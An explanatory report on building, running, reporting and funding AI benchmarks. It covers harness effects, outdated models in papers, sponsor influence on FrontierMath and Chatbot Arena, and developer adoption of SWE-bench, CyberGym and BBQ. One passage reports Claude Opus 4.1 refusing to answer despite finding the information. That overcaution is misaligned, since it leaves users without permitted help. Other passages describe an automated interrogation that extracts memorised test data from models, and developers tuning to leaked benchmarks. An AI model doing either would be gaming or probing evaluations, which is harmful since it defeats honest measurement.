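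Even three runs per task can reveal a large gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 54.2% of one group of 48 tasks and all three times on 31.2%. Running every task eight times, as in τ-bench, would raise the law faculty's total from 3,000 rollouts to 8,000. A cheaper plan is to run all 200 tasks three times, then run a random 50 of them another five times. This adds 1,250 rollouts, which would cost about $2,300 at the average price. The eight-run result would be rough, with an interval of about ±12 points at a score of 25%, but precise enough to detect a drop like GPT-4o's.

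### The same model with a different harness

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, came on the same day from different harnesses. An error bar on either score would not have shown that a different harness could produce the other, because it covers only chance differences between tasks or runs.

To compare models, a group should give them all the same harness, as ARC Prize does for its like-for-like figure. To find out what a model can do at its best, the group should adapt the harness to that model and put similar effort into adapting it for every other model it tests. Mixing the two approaches can make an ordinary model look like the leader. Kapoor and colleagues found that four or more of their models had been tested with the same scaffold on only two of their nine benchmarks.

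Smaller choices can also change a finding. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes two tests of OpenAI's o3 and the older o1 on virology problems. OpenAI asked the models to choose a single correct answer, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which makes the benchmark, later required them to find every correct answer. On this harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The two tests also used slightly different sets of questions, which may explain part of the change.

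Prompts can also interfere with a test. The prompt for AssistantBench, a set of web tasks, includes an instruction not to guess. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, followed it so strictly that they gave no answer even after finding the right information. A group can catch such problems by reading each model's failures separately, since an instruction may affect only some models.

The software can also change during a study. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replace the model behind a name without notice. Services that resell access may supply a compressed version, which can behave differently. An update to OpenAI's API broke several scaffolds by removing one setting. Scaffolds can fail without showing an error, which makes the model look worse. A simple precaution is to run the same ten tasks on the first and last day and investigate any difference larger than chance would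 explain.

### Old models in new papers

By the time a paper comes out, its results may describe models that few people still use. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured this in language model evaluations published from January 2022 to April 2026. They found 112,303 candidates in a database of research papers and kept 18,574 that tested a named model on a practical task in areas such as medicine, law or coding.

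The researchers compared models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory to combine results from many benchmarks into one number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a score of 150 doesn't mean that a model can do any particular task. The index may also underrate specialised models, such as one trained for medicine.

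For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor compared the highest-ranked model tested with the best model publicly available at the time of the test, and subtracted the first model's index value from the second's. If a paper's best model scored 130 and the best available one scored 142, the gap would be 12 points. The median gap across 12,668 papers was 10.45 points, about half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

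The size of that gap is uncertain because most papers don't say when the tests took place. Of the papers whose full text was available, only 18.4% gave a date. For the rest, the researchers assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. A paper published on 1 July 2025 would get a test date of 2 January, and any model released after that date would not count as available.

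This assumption greatly affects the median gap, which is 14.84 points if papers appeared on the day of testing and 3.83 if they appeared a year later. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model in the index, the median was 3.52. These papers may be unusual, since authors who give a date may also choose models more carefully. Fields also differed, with 28% of medical papers giving a date compared with 5% of coding papers. The evidence that papers tend to lag behind is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular figure.

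By the researchers' main estimate, the gap grew by 4.07 points for each later year of publication. The best available model improved by about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so the gap grew about a third as fast. The gap still grew under every delay they tried and on two other scales of model ability. They cite a separate study of medical papers that also found a growing delay between a model's release and the publication of tests on it.

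Some of the underlying data is weak. An AI model read the papers, and when two people checked a sample of 177, they named the same main model in only 72%. This was below the standard the researchers had set, and under their own plan they should have stopped to fix the problem. Some papers also gave the model's name only as "ChatGPT". Treating all of these as GPT-3.5 may exaggerate the gap, but guessing the version from the publication date lowered the median only to 9.01.

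A paper that tested an old model may still reach the right conclusion, because a newer model might fail the same tasks. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests, and they could not tell whether papers used older models because of slow publication, the cost of better models or lack of access to them. The risk of a wrong conclusion is greater when a paper describes its findings too broadly. They estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general instead of the models tested.

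Old results are even harder to interpret when papers omit the settings used. Among papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether it was on. Only 36 of 3,052 full texts gave every setting that applied to their main model. Small losses from poor settings can compound. If nine settings each independently kept 95% of the possible score, together they would keep only 63%.

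A small group can't shorten peer review, but it can run the newest model just before submission. One run on 200 tasks costs about $370 at the leaderboard's average cost. If that is too expensive, a balanced set of 40 tasks would at least show whether the main finding is already out of date.

### What a paper has to report

Poor reporting extends beyond academic papers. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the prompt format or the temperature (which controls how random a model's output is). For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about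 half the time.

Developers' reports are an incomplete guide to good practice. Reed and colleagues compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a list of 28 reporting criteria for chemical and biological tests. None included an example question, a full description of the elicitation, or an account of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Each report included useful details that the others lacked, so the developers could have improved their reports by adopting one another's practices.

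Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a shorter, 13-item checklist for evaluations in any field. They want journals to reject papers that omit any of three items: the exact model version, the reasoning mode, and whether the paper claims to describe the best available AI or only a particular class of model. They estimate that reporting all three takes about two sentences. A separate version of the checklist makes the model version and the test date essential instead. Since a date takes only a few words, a group should report all four items.

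The next table combines the main items from the checklists with the points about cost and repeated runs. Its entries describe one model in the law faculty's study, and the details are invented.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and access | The full identifier, such as claude-opus-4-7, through the developer's API |
| Dates of the runs | 3 to 9 November 2026 |
| Reasoning and sampling | Reasoning on, high effort; default temperature; at most 64,000 output tokens |
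| Tools, scaffold and harness | Search and file reading, no internet; harness version 1.2; all prompts in the appendix |
| Tasks and runs | 200 tasks, three runs each; 14 crashed runs repeated; six refusals counted as failures |
| Scores | 43% on average (95% interval 37% to 49%); 31% on all three runs |
| Grader | A program compares rulings with the key; two lawyers agreed with 48 of 50 verdicts |
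| Comparison with people | Five law librarians solved 71% of 40 tasks, with two hours for each |
| Cost | $2,900 in API fees, with a cap of $10 per rollout |
| Scope of the claim | This model's ability to find overruling decisions in one country's courts |

The paper should also explain any change from a benchmark's usual method, such as a different answer format, and include at least one task with its answer. An example is useful even when the benchmark is private, and it makes only one task public. A reader who sees one court file, the question and the expected ruling can judge what the task demands much better than a reader who is told only that it tests "legal reasoning".

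## Paying for the work and staying independent

A group that builds a benchmark has to pay for three things: experts and programmers to make the tasks, model runs on those tasks, and maintenance for years after the paper comes out. The table estimates all three costs for the law faculty, using invented pay rates and a price of $5 per rollout.

| Bill | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Making the tasks | 250 hours of lawyers' time at $50 an hour; a programmer for six months at $40,000 | $52,500 |
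| First runs | 3,000 rollouts | $15,000 |
| Three years of upkeep | Eight new models a year, with 600 rollouts each; four hours of repairs a week at $50 an hour | $103,200 |

Upkeep is 60% of the total because every new model needs another 600 rollouts. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average price per rollout, upkeep would fall to about $58,000, which is still more than the tasks cost to make. Applicants can easily leave this cost out of a proposal, since most of it comes after a typical grant has ended.

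The hardest benchmarks cost far more. On Epoch AI's podcast, the host worried about spending millions of dollars on benchmarks that saturate within a year or two. Adamczewski guessed that OpenAI had spent millions on GDPval, a set of office tasks that people grade. He thinks such sums are reasonable if people care enough about the answers, and they may care more as AI becomes more powerful. Burnham suggested comparing benchmark budgets with AI companies' revenue. Even an expensive benchmark costs little compared with that revenue, but the revenue belongs to the companies whose models the benchmark tests.

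The only estimate of FrontierMath's cost is a rough one from outside. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* used Epoch AI's job adverts to estimate $400,000 to $2 million. The commenter assumed about 1,000 problems at $300 to $1,000 each, but OpenAI commissioned 300. At those rates, writers' fees for 300 problems would be $90,000 to $300,000, not counting pay for managers and full-time contributors.

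### Where the money comes from

Most of the schemes open to small groups provide computing time or API credits. Money to pay experts is harder to find, and money for upkeep is harder still.

NSF, the US government's main funder of basic science, reports that the pilot of its National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) has supported over 800 projects since 2024. In September 2026, NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run NAIRR as a lasting service under a five-year, $35 million agreement, according to Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026). That money funds the centre, while researchers receive computing time.

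*KB008*, a guide from UCR Research Computing at the University of California, Riverside, also lists API credits for OpenAI and Anthropic models, which are more useful than GPUs to a group that tests closed models. According to the NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*, the first call gave priority to testing and evaluating AI systems, so a benchmark should fit the programme's purpose. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* describes monthly reviews and 12-month awards.

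Britain's AI Research Resource and the EU's EuroHPC programme also allocate time on public supercomputers. This helps researchers run open-weight models but doesn't cover API fees for closed ones.

Britain has also offered money for making the tasks. Innovate UK's *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets* invited projects costing £500,000 to £750,000. Startup Networks' *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets* gives the total funding as up to £4.5 million, enough for six to nine projects if the grants covered each project's full cost. A business or a research and technology organisation had to lead each project, so a university would have needed a partner to apply.

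Philanthropic grants can be more flexible. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, once invited anyone, including academics, to propose benchmarks for agents, and its grants covered API credits and other computing. *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025) announced grants from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and cited SWE-bench and ARC Prize as examples of the work the firm wanted to support. The firm takes no stake in projects that receive these grants, but it invests in AI companies.

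Developers' research credits are usually about $1,000. Some developers have also given cash. In an older call, Meta AI offered awards of $15,000 to $55,000 for work on benchmarks, including university overhead of up to 40% of project costs. At the full rate, a university would keep about $15,700 of the largest award, leaving $39,300 for the research.

Snorkel AI, which sells data and expert labour to AI developers, runs the Open Benchmarks Grants scheme. In a July press release, Snorkel AI (2026) called it a $3 million commitment and listed funding among its benefits. However, Snorkel AI's *Terms & conditions* rule out cash, and any grant amount is the estimated value of services. A research group can get engineers' time, credits for other companies' platforms, and experts to write and check tasks, but it can't use the grant to pay a doctoral student. Competition is probably stiff, since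 the company had received hundreds of applications and named six projects in its first group.

Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data-science competitions, is unusual in taking on part of the upkeep. Its offer, reproduced in 71North's *Benchmarks Resource Grants* on a Northern Illinois University site, includes running new models on the benchmark as they come out and updating the leaderboard. This could save the law faculty most of the $72,000 set aside for later runs, though the group would still have to repair faulty tasks.

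| Source | What a group gets | Who can apply | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Computing time, some API credits | Researchers at US institutions | Moving from pilot to lasting service; check the current call |
| Innovate UK | A grant towards a project of 6 to 12 months | UK partnerships led by a business or research organisation | Closed on 27 May |
| Open Philanthropy | Cash, including for API credits | Anyone | Older call; look for a successor |
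| OpenAI | Up to $1,000 in API credits | Researchers at universities, research organisations and some nonprofits | Open |
| Meta AI | $15,000 to $55,000 | Researchers with proposals on benchmarking | Older call, closed |
| Snorkel AI | Expert data work, engineering, credits | Researchers, labs and engineers | Open, with rolling review |
| Kaggle | Model access, computing, leaderboard updates | Researchers building new benchmarks | Invites applications; no closing date given |

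The law faculty could combine several of these. It might pay the programmer with university money, ask Snorkel AI to help with checking, and have Kaggle run later models. But it would then depend on Snorkel AI, which sells data to developers, and on Kaggle, which belongs to a developer.

### What a sponsor can influence

A sponsor can affect a benchmark as early as the choice of topic, even if it never asks for a false result. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks should shape the frontier, not just measure it* (2026) describes what the company values in a benchmark, including room for models to improve and tasks that others can easily adapt for training. These criteria are reasonable, but they also suit a company that sells training data. Such a company may be less interested in a benchmark for a field where no developer plans to buy data.

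Snorkel AI reduces this risk by taking advice from a committee of academics and people from industry, according to its *$3M in research grants*. One of its first projects, Terminal-Bench 2.1, corrected 28 tasks in an existing benchmark, so the company doesn't support only new tests that create demand for data.

A developer that sees the tasks early gains a more direct advantage. It could train on the answers, or it could run the benchmark on dozens of trial models and keep the training method that scores best. The final model would then be partly tuned to the benchmark even if it never saw an answer during training. Several commenters on the LessWrong post were more concerned about this than about training on the problems themselves.

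Control over publication can be just as important. A sponsor may ask to approve a paper, keep its role secret or decide when the results appear, and it may be able to end its support. Snorkel AI lets authors keep their papers and intellectual property, but it can end a group's participation at any time. A group that depends on the company's experts to finish its tasks would find it hard to ignore the company's objections.

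### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming its sponsor. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on the benchmark, up from a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. A LessWrong user then complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying or who would see their work.

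Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied to the post that this had been a mistake. The contract had barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and he wrote that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians that an AI laboratory was involved, but not which one. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

OpenAI replied that it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the o3 score was genuine but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI had not seen. That held-out set was still being written.

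Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see every problem, and every solution except those for a planned held-out set of 50 problems. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

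The economist Paul Romer considered the held-out set a sham. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he pointed out that OpenAI would have the 50 problems in advance and could pay mathematicians to solve them, while its competitors could not see them at all. He was right about what the arrangement allowed, but he had no evidence that OpenAI had paid anyone to solve the problems.

For Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, Epoch AI later withheld 20 of the 48 problems and their solutions from OpenAI, so Romer's objection no longer applies to those 20. In Tiers 1 to 3, OpenAI still has all 290 problems and lacks the solutions to only 53.

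The split lets readers look for signs that OpenAI's access helped. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives these results for GPT-5.4 Pro and says neither difference is statistically significant.

| Part of FrontierMath | Solved when OpenAI had the solutions | Solved when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, also did better on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI couldn't see, solving 50% of them against 18% of the others, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. If OpenAI had trained on its copies, one would expect the opposite. But the held-out problems may simply be easier, and the evidence from the other tiers is weaker. Those tiers have only 53 held-out problems, so the 95% range for the ten-point gap runs from about −5 to 25 points, and a sizable advantage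 could go undetected. It would help to measure the same gap for another company's models, which should have had no access to either set.

Romer also expected OpenAI to block an independent test of o3. Epoch AI has at least tested later OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4 before its release, and published the split results. Its page for the 2026 version of FrontierMath discloses, near the top, OpenAI's funding and exclusive access.

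Epoch AI also changed how it pays for new work. A grant from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences supported its *FrontierMath: Open Problems*. To help pay for more problems, Epoch AI sells access to the programs that check solutions, and promises to offer this access on uniform terms and never exclusively. Buyers must report any success, and they share publication rights with Epoch AI and the mathematician who contributed the problem. Even so, Epoch AI earns money from organisations that may want to test their models on its benchmark.

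### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

A developer can gain an advantage from private access to an evaluation without sponsoring it. Chatbot Arena, the voting website now called Arena, let developers test unreleased models under false names before choosing which to launch. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data on prompts and votes, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third.

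Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 15 points too high. If the developer could publish that score and discard the others, it would rise in the ranking without having a better model.

The team behind the site disputed several of the study's figures. It said that it had described its testing policy publicly in 2024, that any developer could submit models, and that it published scores only for versions available to the public. This answers part of the criticism, because new votes after a release gradually remove the effect of luck. But a developer that privately tests ten versions with different writing styles learns which style voters like, and new votes don't remove that advantage.

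Many of the study's authors worked at Cohere, a smaller developer with models on the same leaderboard, so the critics had a conflict of interest too. Their university co-authors reduce this concern, but the disputed figures are still worth checking against the site's reply.

The site's organisers said they would change how they choose which models voters see. In 2025 their university project became a company, raised $100 million from investors and began selling evaluations. The company can now afford to maintain the site for years, but some of its customers want a high place in its ranking.

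### Safeguards and their gaps

The easiest safeguard is for a group to disclose its funding to contributors before they start work. A mathematician who learns about a sponsor from the published paper can no longer decide whether to take part. The group should name the sponsor and specify what the sponsor will be able to see, because FrontierMath's contributors could not have learned from "funded by an AI company" that OpenAI would receive their solutions. Disclosure helps other people decide how far to trust the results, but it doesn't limit what the sponsor does with the tasks.

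A held-out set gives better protection if the sponsor can see neither the questions nor the answers. The FrontierMath results show that a small held-out set can prove little, so a group should work out beforehand how large a gap in scores it could detect. If the law faculty held back 100 of its 200 tasks and a model scored around 40%, its scores on the two halves would have to differ by about 14 points to stand out from chance.

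Testing a closed model also sends the questions to its developer's computers. Some developers offer accounts that keep little or no record of what users send. A group should ask for one before it runs held-out tasks, though it still has to trust the developer to keep its word. The group could also run those tasks only at major releases, which gives the developer fewer chances to collect them.

A written right to publish prevents a sponsor from suppressing an unwelcome result, but it may not let the group disclose who the sponsor is. Epoch AI was free to publish test results on FrontierMath while it still needed permission to reveal who had paid for the benchmark. The contract should therefore state that the group may disclose the sponsor's name and access to the tasks, and from what date. Any promise not to train on the tasks should also be in writing, and should rule out using them to choose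 between trial models. One FrontierMath contributor doubted that such a promise would reassure anyone, since outsiders can't easily check whether a company has kept it. A written promise would at least give the group a legal claim if evidence of a breach came out later.

Having several sponsors makes it easier to refuse one of them. It helps less if they all want the same thing, such as to see the tasks early. Sponsors' conditions can also clash. Snorkel AI requires groups to release the datasets they create through its programme under an open licence, which could rule out a held-out set. A group that wants a held-out set should get a written exception or pay for those tasks with other money.

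Some groups will turn down all developer funding because of these complications. This is easier for an audit than for a benchmark with a six-figure budget. Free API credits from the company under test can still create some dependence, but a group can limit it by paying for the main runs itself and using the credits for trial runs.

### Papers, upkeep and staff who leave

Academics advance by publishing new papers, and most of the credit for a benchmark comes from its first paper. Correcting its tasks two years later may take weeks and produce nothing a hiring committee would count. The typical project in Hao and colleagues' survey lasted 123 days, while GPQA remained useful for about two years. By the time users report a benchmark's faults, the students who built it may have graduated or moved to other projects.

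Adamczewski sees a similar problem before release. He thinks academics tend to work for months on a polished paper and share nothing until it is finished. He would prefer small releases with continual improvements, as in open-source software. This would suit a field where models change every few months. But if a doctoral student releases 30 tasks early, another group may publish a larger version first, so supervisors would need to give credit for the early release.

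Universities also struggle to keep the people who can do this work. The LessWrong commenter found that Epoch AI advertised a project leader's job at $200,000 a year, which few academic grants could match. Even Epoch AI was short of engineers. Adamczewski, the main experienced engineer on MirrorCode, thinks the project would have gone much faster with three. A large share of new AI PhDs go straight to industry, which hires many of the people who might otherwise do this work at universities. Members of the SWE-bench team later built ProgramBench largely at Meta, where they had more resources but worked for an AI developer.

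A group can partly correct for these incentives in its grant application. It can ask for a programmer's time in the second and third years, name the person who will answer error reports, and plan a short paper for each major correction so that the work counts towards someone's career. The law faculty's library already employs permanent staff who track new rulings, and they may be better placed to maintain the answer key than a postdoc whose contract ends in a year.

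## How developers come to use an outside benchmark

A benchmark has the most influence when developers run it on their new models, but few benchmarks are used by more than one or two developers. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) found 231 benchmarks in the launch announcements for 139 models that 11 large developers released in 2025. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in only one release. The study leaves out benchmarks that no developer mentioned, so a new benchmark's prospects are worse than these figures suggest.

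Academics make up a smaller share of the authors of recent benchmarks, at least of those that Western developers highlight.

| Who highlighted the benchmarks | Academics among the authors of all benchmarks | Academics among the authors of 2025 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 developers | 39.0% | 33.0% |
| Western developers | 38.2% | 27.9% |
| Chinese developers | 42.8% | 45.4% |

These figures count authors, so one paper with a hundred authors weighs as much as twenty papers with five. The 2025 column also favours industry, because it covers only benchmarks that were released and appeared in an announcement in the same year. A developer can publish its own benchmark on the day it launches a model, while a university group has to wait for a developer to notice its benchmark. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that developers had at least partly made and used on their own models.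 Of these, 19 dated from 2025. Such benchmarks made up about 29% of the study's 2025 benchmarks and 10% of its older ones.

University researchers led the work on three of the top four benchmarks in a ranking by Baack and colleagues. GPQA Diamond, the coding test LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, placed second to fourth, behind the competition problems of AIME 2025. The ranking used √(developers × releases) so that one company with many releases couldn't dominate it. A benchmark that nine developers highlight in 16 releases scores 12, while one that a single developer highlights in 36 releases scores 6. But use falls off quickly down the list, from 46.8% of the announcements for AIME 2025 to 24.5% for the tenth most mentioned benchmark and 16.0% for the fifteenth.

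When developers adopt a benchmark, they do so quickly. About 60% of the benchmarks in the study dated from 2024 or 2025. Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025, was the ninth most popular benchmark of that year. SWE-bench Verified spread fastest of the 2025 benchmarks, but it had a head start of several months because OpenAI had released it in August 2024.

The study covers only announcements, not model cards or other technical documents, where developers usually report safety tests. That is probably why Baack and colleagues found no safety benchmark among the 231.

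### Routes into use

Benchmarks reach developers through announcements and by other routes, some of which don't require the developer to choose the benchmark.

| Route | Example | Who runs the test | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table in a launch announcement | GPQA Diamond | The developer | A score that outsiders understand at once |
| Version revised by a developer | SWE-bench Verified | The developer, then everyone else | A licence that allows changes |
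| Safety test in a system card | CyberGym, BBQ | The developer | A risk that the developer has to assess |
| Independent leaderboard or index | Epoch AI's benchmarking hub | The leaderboard's staff | Low running costs and room for improvement |
| Government toolkit | Inspect | Any evaluator | Code that already works with the toolkit |
| Commissioned test | FrontierMath | The author or the sponsor | A contract that protects independence |
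| Hiring the authors | ProgramBench | The new employer, and sometimes its rivals | Little that a university would want to do |

Independent leaderboards can choose a benchmark for practical reasons. Epoch AI started its hub with GPQA Diamond and the hardest part of MATH, a set of competition problems, because they were convenient to run, frequently used and not yet saturated. It also lists results from benchmarks that other organisations run, looking for rigorous tests of economically valuable work that would cost too much to run itself. An expensive benchmark can therefore be listed if its authors keep their own leaderboard.

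Indexes are influential, but it is hard to get a benchmark into one. The Artificial Analysis index covers 15 benchmarks, while the database that Reuel and colleagues examined in June 2026 held 635.

A benchmark can gain several users at once through a shared evaluation toolkit. Epoch AI took its GPQA test, with only slight changes, from the collection that accompanies Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. A group that writes its benchmark for Inspect saves the institutes, and anyone else who uses the software, most of the work of trying the benchmark.

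Regulation may create demand for tests that don't exist yet. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) sorts benchmark results by the risk categories in the EU's Code of Practice and shows which benchmarks each score is based on. It cites an earlier study, Bench-2-CoP, which compared existing benchmark questions with the Code and found substantial gaps in coverage. Developers that signed the Code need evidence on those risks, so a small group could do well to build a benchmark for one of those gaps.

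When a developer hires a benchmark's authors, even its rivals may use the next benchmark those authors build, as happened with Meta's ProgramBench. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has one section on ProgramBench for single agents and another for teams of agents. The universities involved benefit less from ProgramBench's success than they did from SWE-bench.

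### SWE-bench and OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

SWE-bench began as a university project in 2023, and ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, selected its paper for a talk in 2024. By then OpenAI had a use for the benchmark under its Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to track whether models are becoming able to act on their own. OpenAI described software engineering as a key part of the framework's "Medium" risk level for autonomy.

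When a benchmark is used to check whether a model is dangerous, faults that lower the score are worse than faults that raise it, because they could make a dangerous model look harmless. OpenAI therefore had professional developers remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench, and on 13 August 2024 it released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

Carlos Jimenez and John Yang, two of SWE-bench's original authors, are also listed as authors on OpenAI's announcement, and the SWE-bench team described the release on its news page as the second part of a collaboration with OpenAI's Preparedness team. OpenAI got a cleaner test. The university team got a review it could hardly have afforded, and the results appeared on the team's own leaderboard.

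SWE-bench Verified then became a standard entry in launch announcements. In 2025 it ranked seventh overall and fourth among closed models in the study by Baack and colleagues. The revision may explain only part of its adoption, since the original already had a public leaderboard and coding was becoming an important product for developers.

In January 2025 Jimenez and colleagues added SWE-bench Multimodal, which uses software tasks with images, to the SWE-bench code. They kept its tests private and had users submit solutions through a cloud service. They also let users run evaluations entirely on rented machines, so they no longer needed a powerful computer of their own.

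In February 2026 the SWE-bench team tested the current generation of models itself, using the same simple agent for each. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) welcomed this on 19 February because developers had reported most of the existing scores themselves. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same.

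One reason was the faulty tests that remained after the first review. The other was contamination, which OpenAI tested for with an automated interrogation:

1. It gave GPT-5 a task's number, description, correct solution and tests.
2. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to get another model to reveal what it remembered about the task, and could change its approach after each reply. The models under test were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview.
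3. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed that GPT-5 had not already given away.
4. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not leaked the answer, and people reviewed the results.

All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini reproduced parts of both when given only a task's number. This is good evidence that the models had seen SWE-bench material in training. It is much weaker evidence of how much their scores had risen as a result, because a model can remember some tasks and still have to solve the others.

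OpenAI switched to SWE-bench Pro and later found many broken tasks there too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still lists results for the 484 of the 500 tasks that work on its computers. Anthropic's September 2026 card has a section on SWE-bench Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal, but none on Verified.

The SWE-bench team lost some control over its benchmark because a company chose the tasks that most people ran and, 18 months later, told the industry to stop using them. But several successors have kept the benchmark's format, which an academic group can reasonably count as a success.

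### CyberGym and BBQ in system cards

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published the CyberGym benchmark in 2025. In each of its 1,507 tasks, an agent receives a rough description of a known security flaw in real open-source software and has to reproduce the flaw.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model solved 83% of the benchmark's 1,507 tasks on the first try, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. With that many tasks, a score near 83% has a 95% margin of error of about two points, so chance can't explain the improvement. R&D World, a trade publication, later listed 81.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview's lead of just over one point could easily come from chance or from differences between the companies' harnesses.

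Anthropic judged CyberGym and attacks on real software to be better guides to a model's ability than capture-the-flag contests, in which an agent breaks into a deliberately weakened system to find a hidden piece of text. It also concluded that Cybench, a university benchmark made from such contests, was no longer a useful measure of frontier models, after Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, in ten attempts out of ten.

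Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its cyber abilities. CyberGym was probably a secondary factor, since the company had already shifted its focus from fixed benchmarks to realistic tasks. The model had also found previously unknown flaws in real programs, which is more alarming than reproducing known ones.

CyberGym appeared in the cards only briefly. The cyber chapter of Anthropic's September card has sections on ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym, but none on CyberGym. This may be because the best models score over 80% on CyberGym, which leaves little room to measure improvement.

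Anthropic's September card still has a section on BBQ, a bias test that researchers at New York University and their colleagues published in 2022. Some of its questions describe two people from different social groups without giving enough information to answer, and a biased model tends to pick the person who fits the stereotype. A test of dangerous abilities stops being informative once every model passes, but developers still want to know whether a new model is more biased than the last. An author's test is therefore more likely to stay in use if it measures unwanted behaviour rather than ability, though it will attract less attention.

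### Authors who never hear back

Many people who build safety benchmarks never learn what happened to their work. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built such benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry at the time. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but still didn't know whether any developer or start-up had used it. Even participants who had tried out benchmarks with clients knew little about wider use.

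Industry participants did not use published benchmarks for their own safety decisions. They relied on internal tests, including deliberate attacks on the model, records of how people used it and user complaints. One participant thought companies often published safety benchmarks for publicity, since nothing in particular happens to a model that scores badly.

Five interviews are too few to show how common these views are, especially since Li and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts and social media. Anthropic's use of CyberGym and BBQ shows that at least one developer runs outside safety tests. But the interviews suggest that an author who hears nothing from developers shouldn't assume the benchmark has succeeded or failed.

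One participant, who built a mental health benchmark, found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm, a difficulty that coding benchmarks mostly avoid. He needed training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling to reach acceptable agreement. Other participants thought such disagreement was worth recording, because people differ about what is safe. A developer that dislikes its score can dispute the labels, so a benchmark's author should publish how closely the experts agreed.

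### Why BIG-Bench failed to spread

Wei, who made two fairly popular benchmarks, says some benchmarks succeed because they have a single main score, enough examples, accurate grading and a task that people care about, and because they are easy to run. It also helps if an important paper uses the benchmark to claim a breakthrough, as early work on step-by-step reasoning did with GSM8K.

BIG-Bench is Wei's main example of a good benchmark that failed to catch on. Hundreds of researchers contributed more than 200 tasks to it. Some tasks measured the probabilities a model gave to fixed answers, while others required it to write text, and the two kinds needed different software. Wei also complains that the benchmark had far too many parts, some with too many examples, and that running everything took a long time.

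He then helped make BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of 23 of the tasks, and developers used it to evaluate Claude, Gemini and Llama. Because the small version reused tasks from the large one, its adoption is fairly good evidence that convenience matters. But two other differences may also have helped: the selection was harder, since it kept tasks on which earlier models had done worse than people, and its authors were mostly at Google, where they could promote it to colleagues.

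The popular benchmarks of 2025 support some of Wei's reasons better than others.

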